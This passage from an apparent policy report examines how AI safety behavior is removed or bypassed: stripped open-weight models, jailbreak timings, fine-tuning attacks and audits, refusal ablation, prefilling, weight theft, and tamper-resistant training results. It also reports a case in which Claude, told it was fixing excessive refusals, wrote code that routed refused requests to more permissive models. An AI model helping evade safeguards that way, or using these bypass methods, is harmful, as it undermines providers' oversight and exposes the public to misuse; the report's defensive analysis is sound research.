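Sites that host models can delete copies, hide them from search results or require users to identify themselves. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or produce malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. But Stokel-Walker found that another stripped version from the same account was still available in November, along with models that other accounts openly advertised for use in attacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

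The policy is part of the difficulty, because a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for crime. The developer of one program that removes refusals told Transformer that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". If the site acts only on how a model is advertised, an uploader can keep it from being taken down by giving it a more neutral name. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could strip models themselves but distinguished this from making stripped models available to everyone.

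A site could instead test how each copy behaves and compare it with the original. Testing all 8,600 copies in the audit would cost about $31,000 if each test took an hour on one rented H200. Testing the largest models would cost more, but most of the copies are small enough to run on home computers. The site would still have to decide what to do with models that have legitimate uses, and requiring identification for the most capable ones might be a reasonable compromise.

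Deleting a model from one site also leaves copies elsewhere. Faisal reported that after Hugging Face disabled the five models containing malicious code, one of them remained available on another platform. Every platform wants to protect its users from such files, so stripped models, which many users want, are even more likely to remain available.

Cloud companies and hosts have the most influence over the largest models, since few adversaries own enough chips to run one. They can check who is renting a dozen or more data-center chips and ask what the machines are for. A host that runs the model itself can also look for dangerous requests, because they pass through its software. None of this affects someone running a small stripped model at home, because no company is involved after the download.

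## What an adversary can do without the weights

An adversary who can't get a model's weights has to work through the company that runs it. That company can refuse requests, log them, close the account and later change the model. The company has less control if it lets customers adjust more of the model.

### Three forms of access

Most people can only send prompts. Developers who use an API can usually also choose settings such as the randomness of answers, the number of answers and the model's standing instructions. Some customers can also use a fine-tuning service to train a private copy of the model on their own data.

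| Access | What the adversary can change | How long the change lasts | What the provider can see | What the provider can block or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The request | One conversation | Requests and answers | Answers, accounts and known jailbreaks |
| Generation settings | Also randomness, number of answers, standing instructions and sometimes filters | As long as the customer keeps sending the same settings | Also the settings | Also the settings |
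| Fine-tuning service | Also the weights of a private copy, through the training data | Until the provider retires or deletes the copy | Also the training data and the tuned model | Also the training job and the tuned model |

Without the weights, an adversary can fully remove safety behavior only through a fine-tuning service, but changing the sampling settings can also weaken safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that an unmodified Llama 2 model answered most of a set of harmful prompts at least once when they increased randomness and tried each prompt repeatedly. To counter this, a provider can limit the range of settings or the number of attempts.

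Control over filters matters more. On its Azure service, Microsoft checks both prompts and answers by default and blocks those above a severity threshold, but customers can configure these checks. If a customer loosens them, safety depends more on the model's own refusals.

Privacy terms also affect what the provider can see. Some customers arrange for zero data retention, so the provider doesn't store their conversations. Businesses with confidential data have good reason to want this, but it leaves investigators little past activity to review.

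### The effort a jailbreak takes

An adversary who can only send prompts has to rely on jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing up to October 2025, reports that testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system they tried. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

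These jailbreaks have become much harder to find in the best-defended models. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. Its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards with a public attack. They needed more than 7 hours and a new attack for the later model, and a novice would probably need far longer.

But this progress is uneven. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a member of the testing team. Jailbreak times for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. A developer's claim that its model resists jailbreaks therefore means little unless the developer specifies the kind of request.

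Davies attributes the gains to companies' investment in safeguards, not to smarter models. In a public attack competition the institute analyzed, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097). Much of the investment has gone into protections outside the model. In a risk report, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, review of conversations afterward, access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and rapid response to new attacks. An adversary who gets past the model's refusals still faces these protections.

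At $100 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $700, which is less than the highest reported price for stripping a leading open-weight model. But the jailbreak may stop working as soon as the provider notices it. Hours of expert work are also a rough measure that can go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, the next attack may require more computing and less skill.

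### Who can still fine-tune a hosted model

Fine-tuning services give an adversary the most powerful access short of the weights. In 2023, fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove most of a commercial model's refusals. By late 2026, fewer customers could use such services for leading models.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organizations that had never used the service. From July 2, it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs.

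Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they came from, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on January 14, 2027. Retirement will also shut down any model whose safety behavior a customer removed through the service, whether or not OpenAI detected the removal, while an adversary with downloaded weights has no such deadline.

Microsoft has kept more of its service open. It said in a 2026 notice that tuned versions of GPT-4o would stop running on its platform on March 31, 2027. For GPT-4.1, it promised customers another year of use after training ends. In May 2026, it also announced that reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 was generally available, but only to customers it approves (Microsoft, 2026). Approval is a sensible control here because the uploaded data may contain no answers to screen.

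### Controls on a fine-tuning customer

A provider can intervene when a customer applies, when the training data arrives, when training ends and when the customer uses the tuned model.

Checks on customers work regardless of what the training data contains, but they depend on the provider knowing who is behind an account. An adversary can get access under someone else's name through stolen credentials or a reseller, and an approved company may have a dishonest employee.

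Providers then screen the training data, typically by running a classifier over it and rejecting sets with too much flagged content (*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, 2025). Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, lists the categories as violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the data exceeds the permitted severity, the job fails, and the customer sees which categories caused the failure and pays nothing. This is fair to honest customers, but a rejection does little to deter an adversary unless the provider also investigates the account.

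Screening can also block legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a fine-tuning job that failed because 70 lines of data contained violence. The customer needed those lines to build a classifier. The organization already had permission to change the filters on deployed models, but that permission didn't cover training.

After training, Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and refuses to deploy it if too many answers are harmful. OpenAI also runs safety tests, which have caused false alarms. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a model had failed even though training with the same data and settings had previously produced a model that passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

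Filters and monitoring at the point of use are the last control. Fine-tuning the model doesn't change a separate classifier, so the classifier stays in place even when the model no longer refuses harmful requests.

Screening fails against small training sets with no harmful content, but the other three controls can still work because they examine the customer, the tuned model or how it is used. These controls also have weaknesses. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) proves that checks on single training examples or single conversations have limits. Li and colleagues found that a defense applied at one stage of fine-tuning rarely stops attacks from another stage, which is a reason to use defenses at several stages.

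### Auditing the data and the model together

Data screening and safety testing work better together, because the data can show what to test. A tuned model may pass a standard safety test and misbehave only under conditions that its training data reveals. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the auditor. It could read the training data, question the model before and after tuning, and run safety tests based on what it found. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

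The researchers used eight attacks from earlier studies, whose data all passed ordinary content moderation, and five harmless fine-tuning jobs. They audited each attack and each job 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of attack audits that the auditor flagged when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% or 5% of harmless audits.

| What the auditor could use | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
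|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, both models and standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, both models and adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these except the standard test, plus data summaries and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The best detection rate, 56.2%, is nearly three times what the standard test achieved alone. But each set of tools was tested on only 100 harmless audits, so a 1% false alarm rate allows just one false alarm. Allowing none cut detection with the fullest set of tools from 56.2% to 6.2%, while the auditor without summaries or code still caught 45.3%, so the ranking of the best versions is uncertain.

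Even a 1% false alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, 10 of them attacks. At the rates in the study, the auditor would flag about 6 attacks and 100 honest jobs, so only about 1 flagged job in 18 would be an attack. The provider would need people to review the flagged jobs, since rejecting them all would turn away many honest customers.

In some of the study's false alarms, the auditor had found real but accidental weaknesses in models the study counted as benign. A provider needs to know less about a customer's intentions to decide whether to deploy a model than to decide whether to ban the customer. It could withhold the model whether the weakness was accidental or deliberate, and ban the customer only if there is evidence of intent.

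An adversary can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 56.2% chance of detection, the chance that at least one of two attempts goes undetected is 1 − 0.562², or 68%. The true figure would depend on the attack, because some were harder to detect than others. Detection is therefore much more useful when the provider can keep a banned customer from returning.

### What monitoring caught and missed

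Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026) provides the best public evidence on monitoring in practice. It describes five cases in which scientists used the company's Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish such evidence from its own platform. None of the cases involved fine-tuning, so they show what people could get from a hosted model without changing it.

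News reports emphasized what Anthropic had stopped. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, led with blocked efforts, citing a grant application for work on the chikungunya virus. According to Anthropic, its biology classifier blocked that application and limited another project to weaker models, but let through most of the work in the other three cases.

The chikungunya application proposed making the virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The classifier blocked every related exchange in May 2026, and staff investigated further because of the affiliation with a military institute. They found a reseller platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform relied on a zero-retention service that hid the content of conversations.

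Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform then used other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude had written much of the code for this because the operator had described the task as fixing excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit later research materials from the same project. The classifier had recognized a dangerous request, but neither it nor the bans stopped the work.

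In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards on the stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models available. Anthropic estimates that they provided limited help, mostly clerical support with analysis and study design. The safeguards succeeded, but the case also shows that an older, lightly protected model can still be useful to someone whose requests a newer model blocks.

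The classifier let the other three cases through mainly because they fell outside what it was built to block. Opus 5, a much stronger model accessed through a reseller with more than a dozen customers, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifier allowed the application, which focused on weakening a virus. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and one told it to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds with medical uses. It banned these two researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions.

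The researchers may not have intended any harm. Anthropic describes them as working scientists and does not accuse them of intending it. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. A better classifier would not fully solve this, because someone developing a vaccine and someone developing a weapon can ask the same question. The company concludes that it should offer help with advanced biology only to users it has verified and keep enough data to investigate misuse.

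These cases also don't show how much Anthropic missed, since it could report only what it found. Anthropic separately reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and identified about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Banning an account also doesn't undo the help its users have already received. The same disclosure describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards stopped many of the group's requests but not all. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that worked offline without Claude.

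### Copying a model through its answers

An adversary with enough resources can reproduce some of a hosted model's abilities without its weights by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Developers commonly distill models to make smaller ones, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing it covertly with Claude. It attributes to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, and more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the peak. These attributions are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

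Distillation transfers abilities but not the original model's safeguards. In Anthropic's research, a distilled model could gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when few of the copied exchanges dealt with those subjects. The copying company could add its own safety training, but the original provider has no control over that.

Copying a model by training on its answers requires far more than safety removal does. The adversary needs a capable model to start from, a lot of computing power and millions of answers, which is realistic for an AI company but not for a hobbyist. A hobbyist can still benefit if the company releases its model. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of using Claude to prepare training data for its GLM models, and stripped copies of one open-weight GLM model are already in circulation. Limits on accounts and unusually heavy use can slow this copying, but Anthropic reports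 that when it banned one pool of Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

### If someone steals the weights

All the controls on a hosted model depend on its weights staying secret. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organization RAND, proposes five security levels for protecting them. Each level specifies the strongest kind of attacker a developer's security should be able to stop.

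| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individual | Several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experts, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organization on a routine operation | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

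An adversary who steals a hosted model might pay about as much to strip its safety behavior as they would for an open-weight model of similar size, so nearly all the expense is in the theft. A developer that improves its security from level 2 to level 3 raises the attack budget it can withstand from $10,000 to $1 million. No published method of training a model to refuse raises the cost of removing that behavior by anything close to that amount.

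Large models are also slow to copy. If the machines holding a model the size of Kimi K3 can send out only one megabyte per second, a thief would need 16 days to copy its 1.4 terabytes over the network, which gives the developer time to notice. An insider who can carry the files out on a storage device avoids this limit, so the developer also has to restrict who can access them.

No theft of a leading model's weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. A thief could remove the model's safety behavior through training or refusal ablation, without the developer checking customers, screening training data or monitoring conversations. Running the model would still require many expensive chips, but an organization that could defeat strong security could probably afford them. A state might keep the model for itself, limiting how many people could misuse it. A criminal group might sell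 or publish it, and then anyone with suitable machines could run a model more capable than the open-weight ones available at the time. The developer could not correct or recall the stolen copy, and might not know it existed, because copying the files leaves the originals in place.

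## Whether training can make released weights resist removal

In independent tests, no training method has yet preserved a published model's safety behavior against a well-tuned attack without badly damaging the model. Once the weights are published, no provider can check customers, data or conversations, so any protection has to be in the weights themselves. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safety behavior persist when other people change the weights.

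*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen of these defenses into those that make harmful training ineffective and those that let it work but make it ruin the model, so that the adversary gets a model that complies with harmful requests but is useless. TAR is a prominent example of the first group and SEAM of the second.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer starts with a model that already has some safeguard and then repeats a cycle. The training program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data as an adversary would, and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will come out less harmful. In symbols, TAR looks for weights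 θ that minimize

λ₁ · (average of H(a(θ)) over simulated attacks a) + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here a(θ) is the model after an attack, and H is its harmfulness. R measures damage to the unattacked model by adding its errors on ordinary text to a penalty for changes in its internal activity on that text. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂, and a larger λ₁ puts more weight on resistance and less on ordinary ability.

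Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps, each of which updates the weights using a small batch of examples. Calculating exactly how every original weight influenced the result would take too much computing, so TAR calculates the gradient at the attacked copy's weights and applies it directly to the original weights.

The choice of H mattered a great deal. When the researchers rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps of an attack, but the loss then fell and stayed low, so an adversary would only have had to continue the attack. For dangerous knowledge, they switched to rewarding the attacked model for spreading its predictions over many possible next words, which eventually thwarted the simulated attacker throughout the attack. For refusal, H is low when the attacked model still prefers refusing to complying.

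TAR was much better at suppressing hazardous knowledge than at preserving refusal. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested it with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. On multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, where guessing scores 25%, the undefended model scored 70.5%. The TAR model averaged 35.2% after the attacks, compared with 61.3% for the best competing method. The version meant to preserve refusal answered 63.9% of harmful requests on average after five fine-tuning attacks, while the ordinary model answered 72.5%.

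Both versions made the model worse at ordinary tasks. General knowledge scores fell by 10.6 points on average across three kinds of dangerous knowledge, and the refusal version's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that resistance varied when the attacker used methods such as LoRA, or learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks. They expected later work to fix this easily.

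### Making harmful training damage the model

SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, proposed, relies on a relation between two gradients. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful completions and g_b the gradient for ordinary tasks. An adversary who takes one step of size η on harmful data changes the weights by −η·g_h. To a first approximation, the loss on ordinary tasks then changes by

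−η · |g_h| · |g_b| · cos(g_h, g_b)

where the cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose both gradients have length 2 and η is 0.01. With a cosine of 0.5, the harmful step lowers the ordinary loss by 0.02, so the model improves at both. With a cosine of −0.5, the same step raises the ordinary loss by 0.02. SEAM trains the model to make the cosine as low as possible, so that every step toward compliance is also a step toward incompetence.

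The full objective has two more parts. One raises the loss on harmful completions, so the adversary must take more steps, which does more damage to the model. The other trains refusals and keeps the released model stable. When the researchers left out the cosine term, attacks no longer harmed the model's general ability, which is good evidence that this term causes the self-destruction.

Wang and colleagues reported that, before any attack, a SEAM version of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 was almost as capable as the original. It averaged 50.8% on four ability tests, against 51.6% for the original, and learned ordinary tasks about as well. It stayed safe under mild attacks, and under the most intense ones its average ability fell below 30%, which is near guessing on some of the tests. They counted an attack as successful if harmfulness rose above 10% while ability stayed above 30%, and no attack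 in their main comparison met both conditions.

One of the paper's other results does cross that line. In attacks using kinds of harm that SEAM's training had not covered, the mildest attack produced a model with 11.7% harmfulness and 49.7% ability. SEAM still helped, since the undefended model reached 27.1% harmfulness under the same attack, but it left the model partly exposed to a mild attack that did not reduce the model's ability.

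SEAM did much worse under ordinary fine-tuning when Kuo and colleagues tested it than in its designers' own test. Kuo and colleagues trained on a mixture that was 10% harmful, after which a SEAM version of Llama 3.1 answered 73.4% of harmful requests, barely less than the undefended model's 76.6%. When Wang and colleagues, who designed SEAM, used a 20% harmful mixture, the SEAM model's harmfulness was 9.5%, against 76.6% without it. Kuo and colleagues trained for longer, used a newer model, and built the defense from a different data collection than the one they attacked with, whereas Wang and colleagues drew both from the same collection. Any of these differences could explain the gap. An adversary can choose both the data and the length of training, so it is safer to rely on the less favorable result.

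### How long resistance lasts

Designers of defenses have generally claimed more resistance than outside teams have found. Casper and colleagues observed that studies of new defenses often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while tests by other teams put the best resistance at several hundred training steps. Comparing examples with steps exaggerates the gap. If each step uses eight examples, 300 steps cover 2,400 examples, which is within the range that designers claimed. Hossain and colleagues restate the comparison with steps on both sides, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports. The gap is probably still real, because other teams have repeatedly broken specific defenses.

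An evaluation can mislead even when everyone counts the same way. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a defense that pushes a model's internal activity on harmful text toward random noise. According to Zloczower and colleagues' summary, a change as small as a different random starting point for the attack could overturn the original conclusions, as could a different training program, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or data set.

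A weak defense can look strong by chance. Suppose an attack succeeds from 30% of random starting points. A developer who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing the attack fail. An adversary needs only one stripped model, and running the attack ten times gives a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of getting at least one.

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens if the adversary only trains for longer. They applied six defenses, including Booster, to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Booster simulates a single harmful step during training and penalizes the model for how much that step lowers the loss on harmful completions. The researchers then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful completions for three passes, at three learning rates.

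All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than the one the adversary started from. The average increase on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale was 0.372, though the smallest was only 0.022. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended version's 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the defenses often did not even delay the attack much.

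Only one combination of defense and model held in every run. VAA, which concentrates on the safety examples a model is handling worst, kept Zephyr's harmfulness score at or below 0.069. But the defended Zephyr started with an ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary version. VAA failed on Qwen3-8B, where harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 as the model's ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. An adversary could have stopped earlier and kept a more harmful and more capable model.

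The researchers attribute these failures to timing. A developer has to choose a defense before release, based on a limited version of the attack, such as a short simulated run or small changes to the weights. The adversary acts afterwards and can train beyond what the developer planned for. This explains why success against a short attack is poor evidence about a long one. It doesn't prove that lasting resistance is impossible, and the experiment did not include TAR or SEAM.

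### Defended models under tuned attacks

TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues' comparison of attacks, is the broadest independent test, because the researchers tuned each attack to each model and rejected results in which the model lost too much utility. They tested five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using weights published by the defenses' designers, and built 21 more defended models by applying seven defenses to three base and chat models. None of these models withstood the full set of attacks while staying useful.

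TAR did better than most defenses but made the model much less accurate. The designers' TAR model had a worst harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. Before any attack, it scored about 18% on the MMLU-Pro exam, against about 45% for the original model and about 10% for guessing. About 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. This loss affects honest users as well as anyone who strips the model. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on the same Llama model and had no effect on the other two models.

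Most of the other defenses made little difference. Four of the seven, including Booster, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two others cut the Llama models' exam accuracy to between 7% and 9% and still allowed average harmfulness of at least 0.70.

The results improved when the researchers tuned two of the defenses against TamperBench's weakened attack, which lasts at most 64 steps. They then searched again for the best attack settings against each defended model.

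| Defense after tuning | Model | Weakened attack, undefended | Weakened attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster | Llama-3-8B base | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR variant | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Booster's result on Qwen3-8B is the best in the study, and the researchers tuned the attack again afterwards, so the result isn't merely due to attack settings that no longer suited the model. Tuning also reduced the damage to ordinary ability in five of six cases. But under the full-strength attack, every version of both defenses, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82. Weights that are almost safe from a weaker attack can therefore be almost defenseless against someone with more harmful data and an extra hour.

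### Attacks that don't follow the gradient

TAR and SEAM are both designed to protect a model against an adversary who trains it. Kuo and colleagues tested them against refusal ablation and prefilling, neither of which involves training. In prefilling, the user writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Across several models and three sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate against the defended models rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

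Ablation accounted for nearly all of the increase in attack success. Prefilling alone never added more than 9 percentage points on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, although it raised success from 1% to 34% on a small Qwen model defended with SEAM.

In the high figures for ablation on the 8-billion-weight models, a request counts as answered if any of 96 edited versions answered it harmfully, while the unattacked model got one try. If each version had an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm from the judge, 62% of requests would have at least one false alarm. The versions are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but the comparison still favors the attack. The table gives the results when the adversary must choose one version in advance, using a separate set of requests.

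| Request set | Defense | No attack | One version chosen in advance | Best of 96 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | SEAM | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| A | TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| B | SEAM | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| B | TAR | 4% | 30% | 68% |
| C | SEAM | 1% | 8% | 93% |
| C | TAR | 29% | 40% | 77% |

SEAM fails under either way of counting. The 8% on set C reflects one badly chosen version, since keeping the five most promising versions raised success to 90%. For TAR, the conclusion depends on how success is counted. On set A, a single edited version did almost no better than the untouched model, so an adversary who needed one dependable stripped copy would not have got it. The TAR figures are less certain than the others because the paper's main results give 62% and 33% for the best of 96 on sets B and C, instead of 68% and 77%.

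In practice, an adversary can ask several versions the same question and keep the best answer. This takes more time and some ability to recognize a good answer, so the high figures apply more to a patient, knowledgeable adversary than to a casual one.

Ablation also did not trigger SEAM's trap. The SEAM model's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell only slightly, from 63% to 61.5%. The trap damages the model when its weights are updated along the harmful gradient, and ablation changes the weights without following that gradient. TAR's MMLU score did not fall, but it was only 47.4% before ablation, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Ablation did make the TAR model worse at following ordinary instructions. Its score for how closely its answers matched reference answers fell from 28.9 to 21.6.

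### A repair for ablation

Kuo and colleagues proposed abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, which applies TAR's basic idea to ablation. During training, ART finds the layer whose ablation would most help an adversary, simulates that edit, and adjusts the weights so that the edited model becomes worse at producing harmful completions. In most of their tests, adding ART to another defense lowered the success of ablation, prefilling, or both together by roughly 10 to 20 points.

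A defense stops an adversary only if it blocks every method the adversary can use. For each version of the model, the last column of the Llama 3.1 comparison therefore gives the higher of the two success rates, which is what an adversary able to use both methods would achieve.

| Version | Fine-tuning | Ablation | Better method for the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6% | 99% | 99% |
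| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% | 76.8% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43% | 67% | 67% |

TAR cut the success of fine-tuning by 26 points, but the success of the adversary's best attack fell by only 16, because ablation still worked. ART cut the success of ablation by 34 points, but an adversary could recover about a third of that by switching to fine-tuning. Combining TAR with ART worked best, but an adversary could still get answers to two thirds of the requests.

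Even 67% is probably too optimistic for the developer, because only a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful. TamperBench found much higher harmfulness when the attacker used only harmful data. ART also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. It raised that rate from 0% to 11% on a small Gemma model without other defenses, but lowered it on the TAR version of that model.

Other defenses against ablation have similar limits. Russinovich describes several that spread refusal over more of an answer or force the model to rebuild it during training. Another defense plants a false signal so that the adversary measures and removes the wrong direction. Measuring the direction again on the defended model brought the attack's success rate back up to 65%.

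### What a higher training price buys

Suppose a defense increased the fine-tuning an adversary needed from 300 steps to 10,000. For a model with 70 billion weights and eight 500-token examples per step, the formula C = 6ND gives about 5 × 10^17 operations for 300 steps and 1.7 × 10^19 for 10,000. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, the cost would rise from about $5 to about $168. Casper and colleagues likewise estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

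A 33-fold increase in the cost of removing safety behavior through training would not raise the minimum cost of removal, because ablating a model of that size costs under $5. The $168 price of training would deter some people only if the defense also blocked ablation. Even then, one person who paid it could publish the result for everyone else.

Raising the adversary's financial cost may be the wrong goal. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need to obtain training data could limit an adversary. A defense might force the adversary to collect thousands of correct harmful completions, which few people could write unaided. But the attacks that broke these defenses used large public datasets.

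### Whom a partial defense does stop

Resistance to weak attacks is most valuable for preventing accidental loss of safety behavior during ordinary fine-tuning. A company that adapts a model to its own work usually trains briefly, on data with little or no harmful content, and does not search for the most damaging settings. TamperBench's weakened attack, which uses 2% harmful data, is fairly close to what might happen if a few bad examples slipped into such a company's training data. In that case, Booster's reduction from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B would turn an unsafe product into a fairly safe one, although the Llama results show that companies can't count on the same benefit.

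There is also some evidence that defenses help preserve safety when the fine-tuning data is harmless. In TamperBench, CRL, a defense that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers, had no effect on average harmfulness under malicious attacks. But after benign fine-tuning, the CRL model's average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM model on 2,000 requests that sound sensitive but are harmless. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 100% to 98%, while the ordinary model's fell to 90%.

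A self-destructing model could lose its abilities when an honest customer trains it on data that happens to include harmful text. In the designers' tests, the SEAM model kept its abilities when a fifth of the data was harmful. A company that trains almost entirely on such text, perhaps to build a content filter, has more reason to worry and should test first.

These defenses can help providers of fine-tuning services more than publishers of weights. A provider that limits the length of training and screens the data restricts the customer to something like the weakened attack, and the customer cannot use ablation. Several of these defenses were first developed to protect such services.

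A partial defense stops people who want a stripped model but give up after trying one standard recipe. It may also delay removal after a release, until someone more skilled finds a method that works and shares the result. No study covered here measures how long that takes for a defended model, so a developer can't count on a particular delay.

### Judging a new claim of tamper resistance

Few developers publish the evidence needed to judge their own models. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Someone assessing a new defense, or a model that comes with one, can ask these questions:

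- Did the testers try methods that need no training? A result for fine-tuning alone leaves ablation and prefilling open.
- Did they tune each attack to the defended model? Russinovich's rule is a good standard: a fresh attack on the defended weights must first succeed in removing refusal, and if it fails, the testers look for a stronger attack instead of crediting the defense.
- Was harmfulness still rising when the attack stopped? Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring it throughout a long run.
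- How much did the attack cost in dollars or computing time? Steps and examples are hard to compare across studies.
- How many random starting points, data sets and training programs did the testers use, and what was the worst result?
- How did an undefended copy of the same model do under the same attack, with the same number of attempts per request?
- What did the defense do to the released model's abilities, and how often does it refuse harmless requests?
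- Did anyone other than the designers run the tests, and on a model of similar size?

The answers will rarely all be good, and which ones matter most depends on how the model is offered. For published weights, a missing ablation test is reason enough to assume the model offers little resistance. For a fine-tuning service, how the defense handles small amounts of harmful data matters more than how it handles long attacks.

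*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a newer defense, PATCHER, and reports that it consistently outperforms other defenses as the attack gets longer. The study also tests adversaries who know about the defense and change the training settings or the loss in response. But outperforming defenses that fail is weak evidence of safety, so it is more useful to compare attack success rates against PATCHER with those against an undefended model. The study suggests that simulating attackers with other learning rates and optimizers could improve the method, so its resistance probably still depends on which attacks the developer simulates. A developer planning to publish weights would also want another team to test PATCHER against ablation.

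## Withholding or falsifying dangerous knowledge

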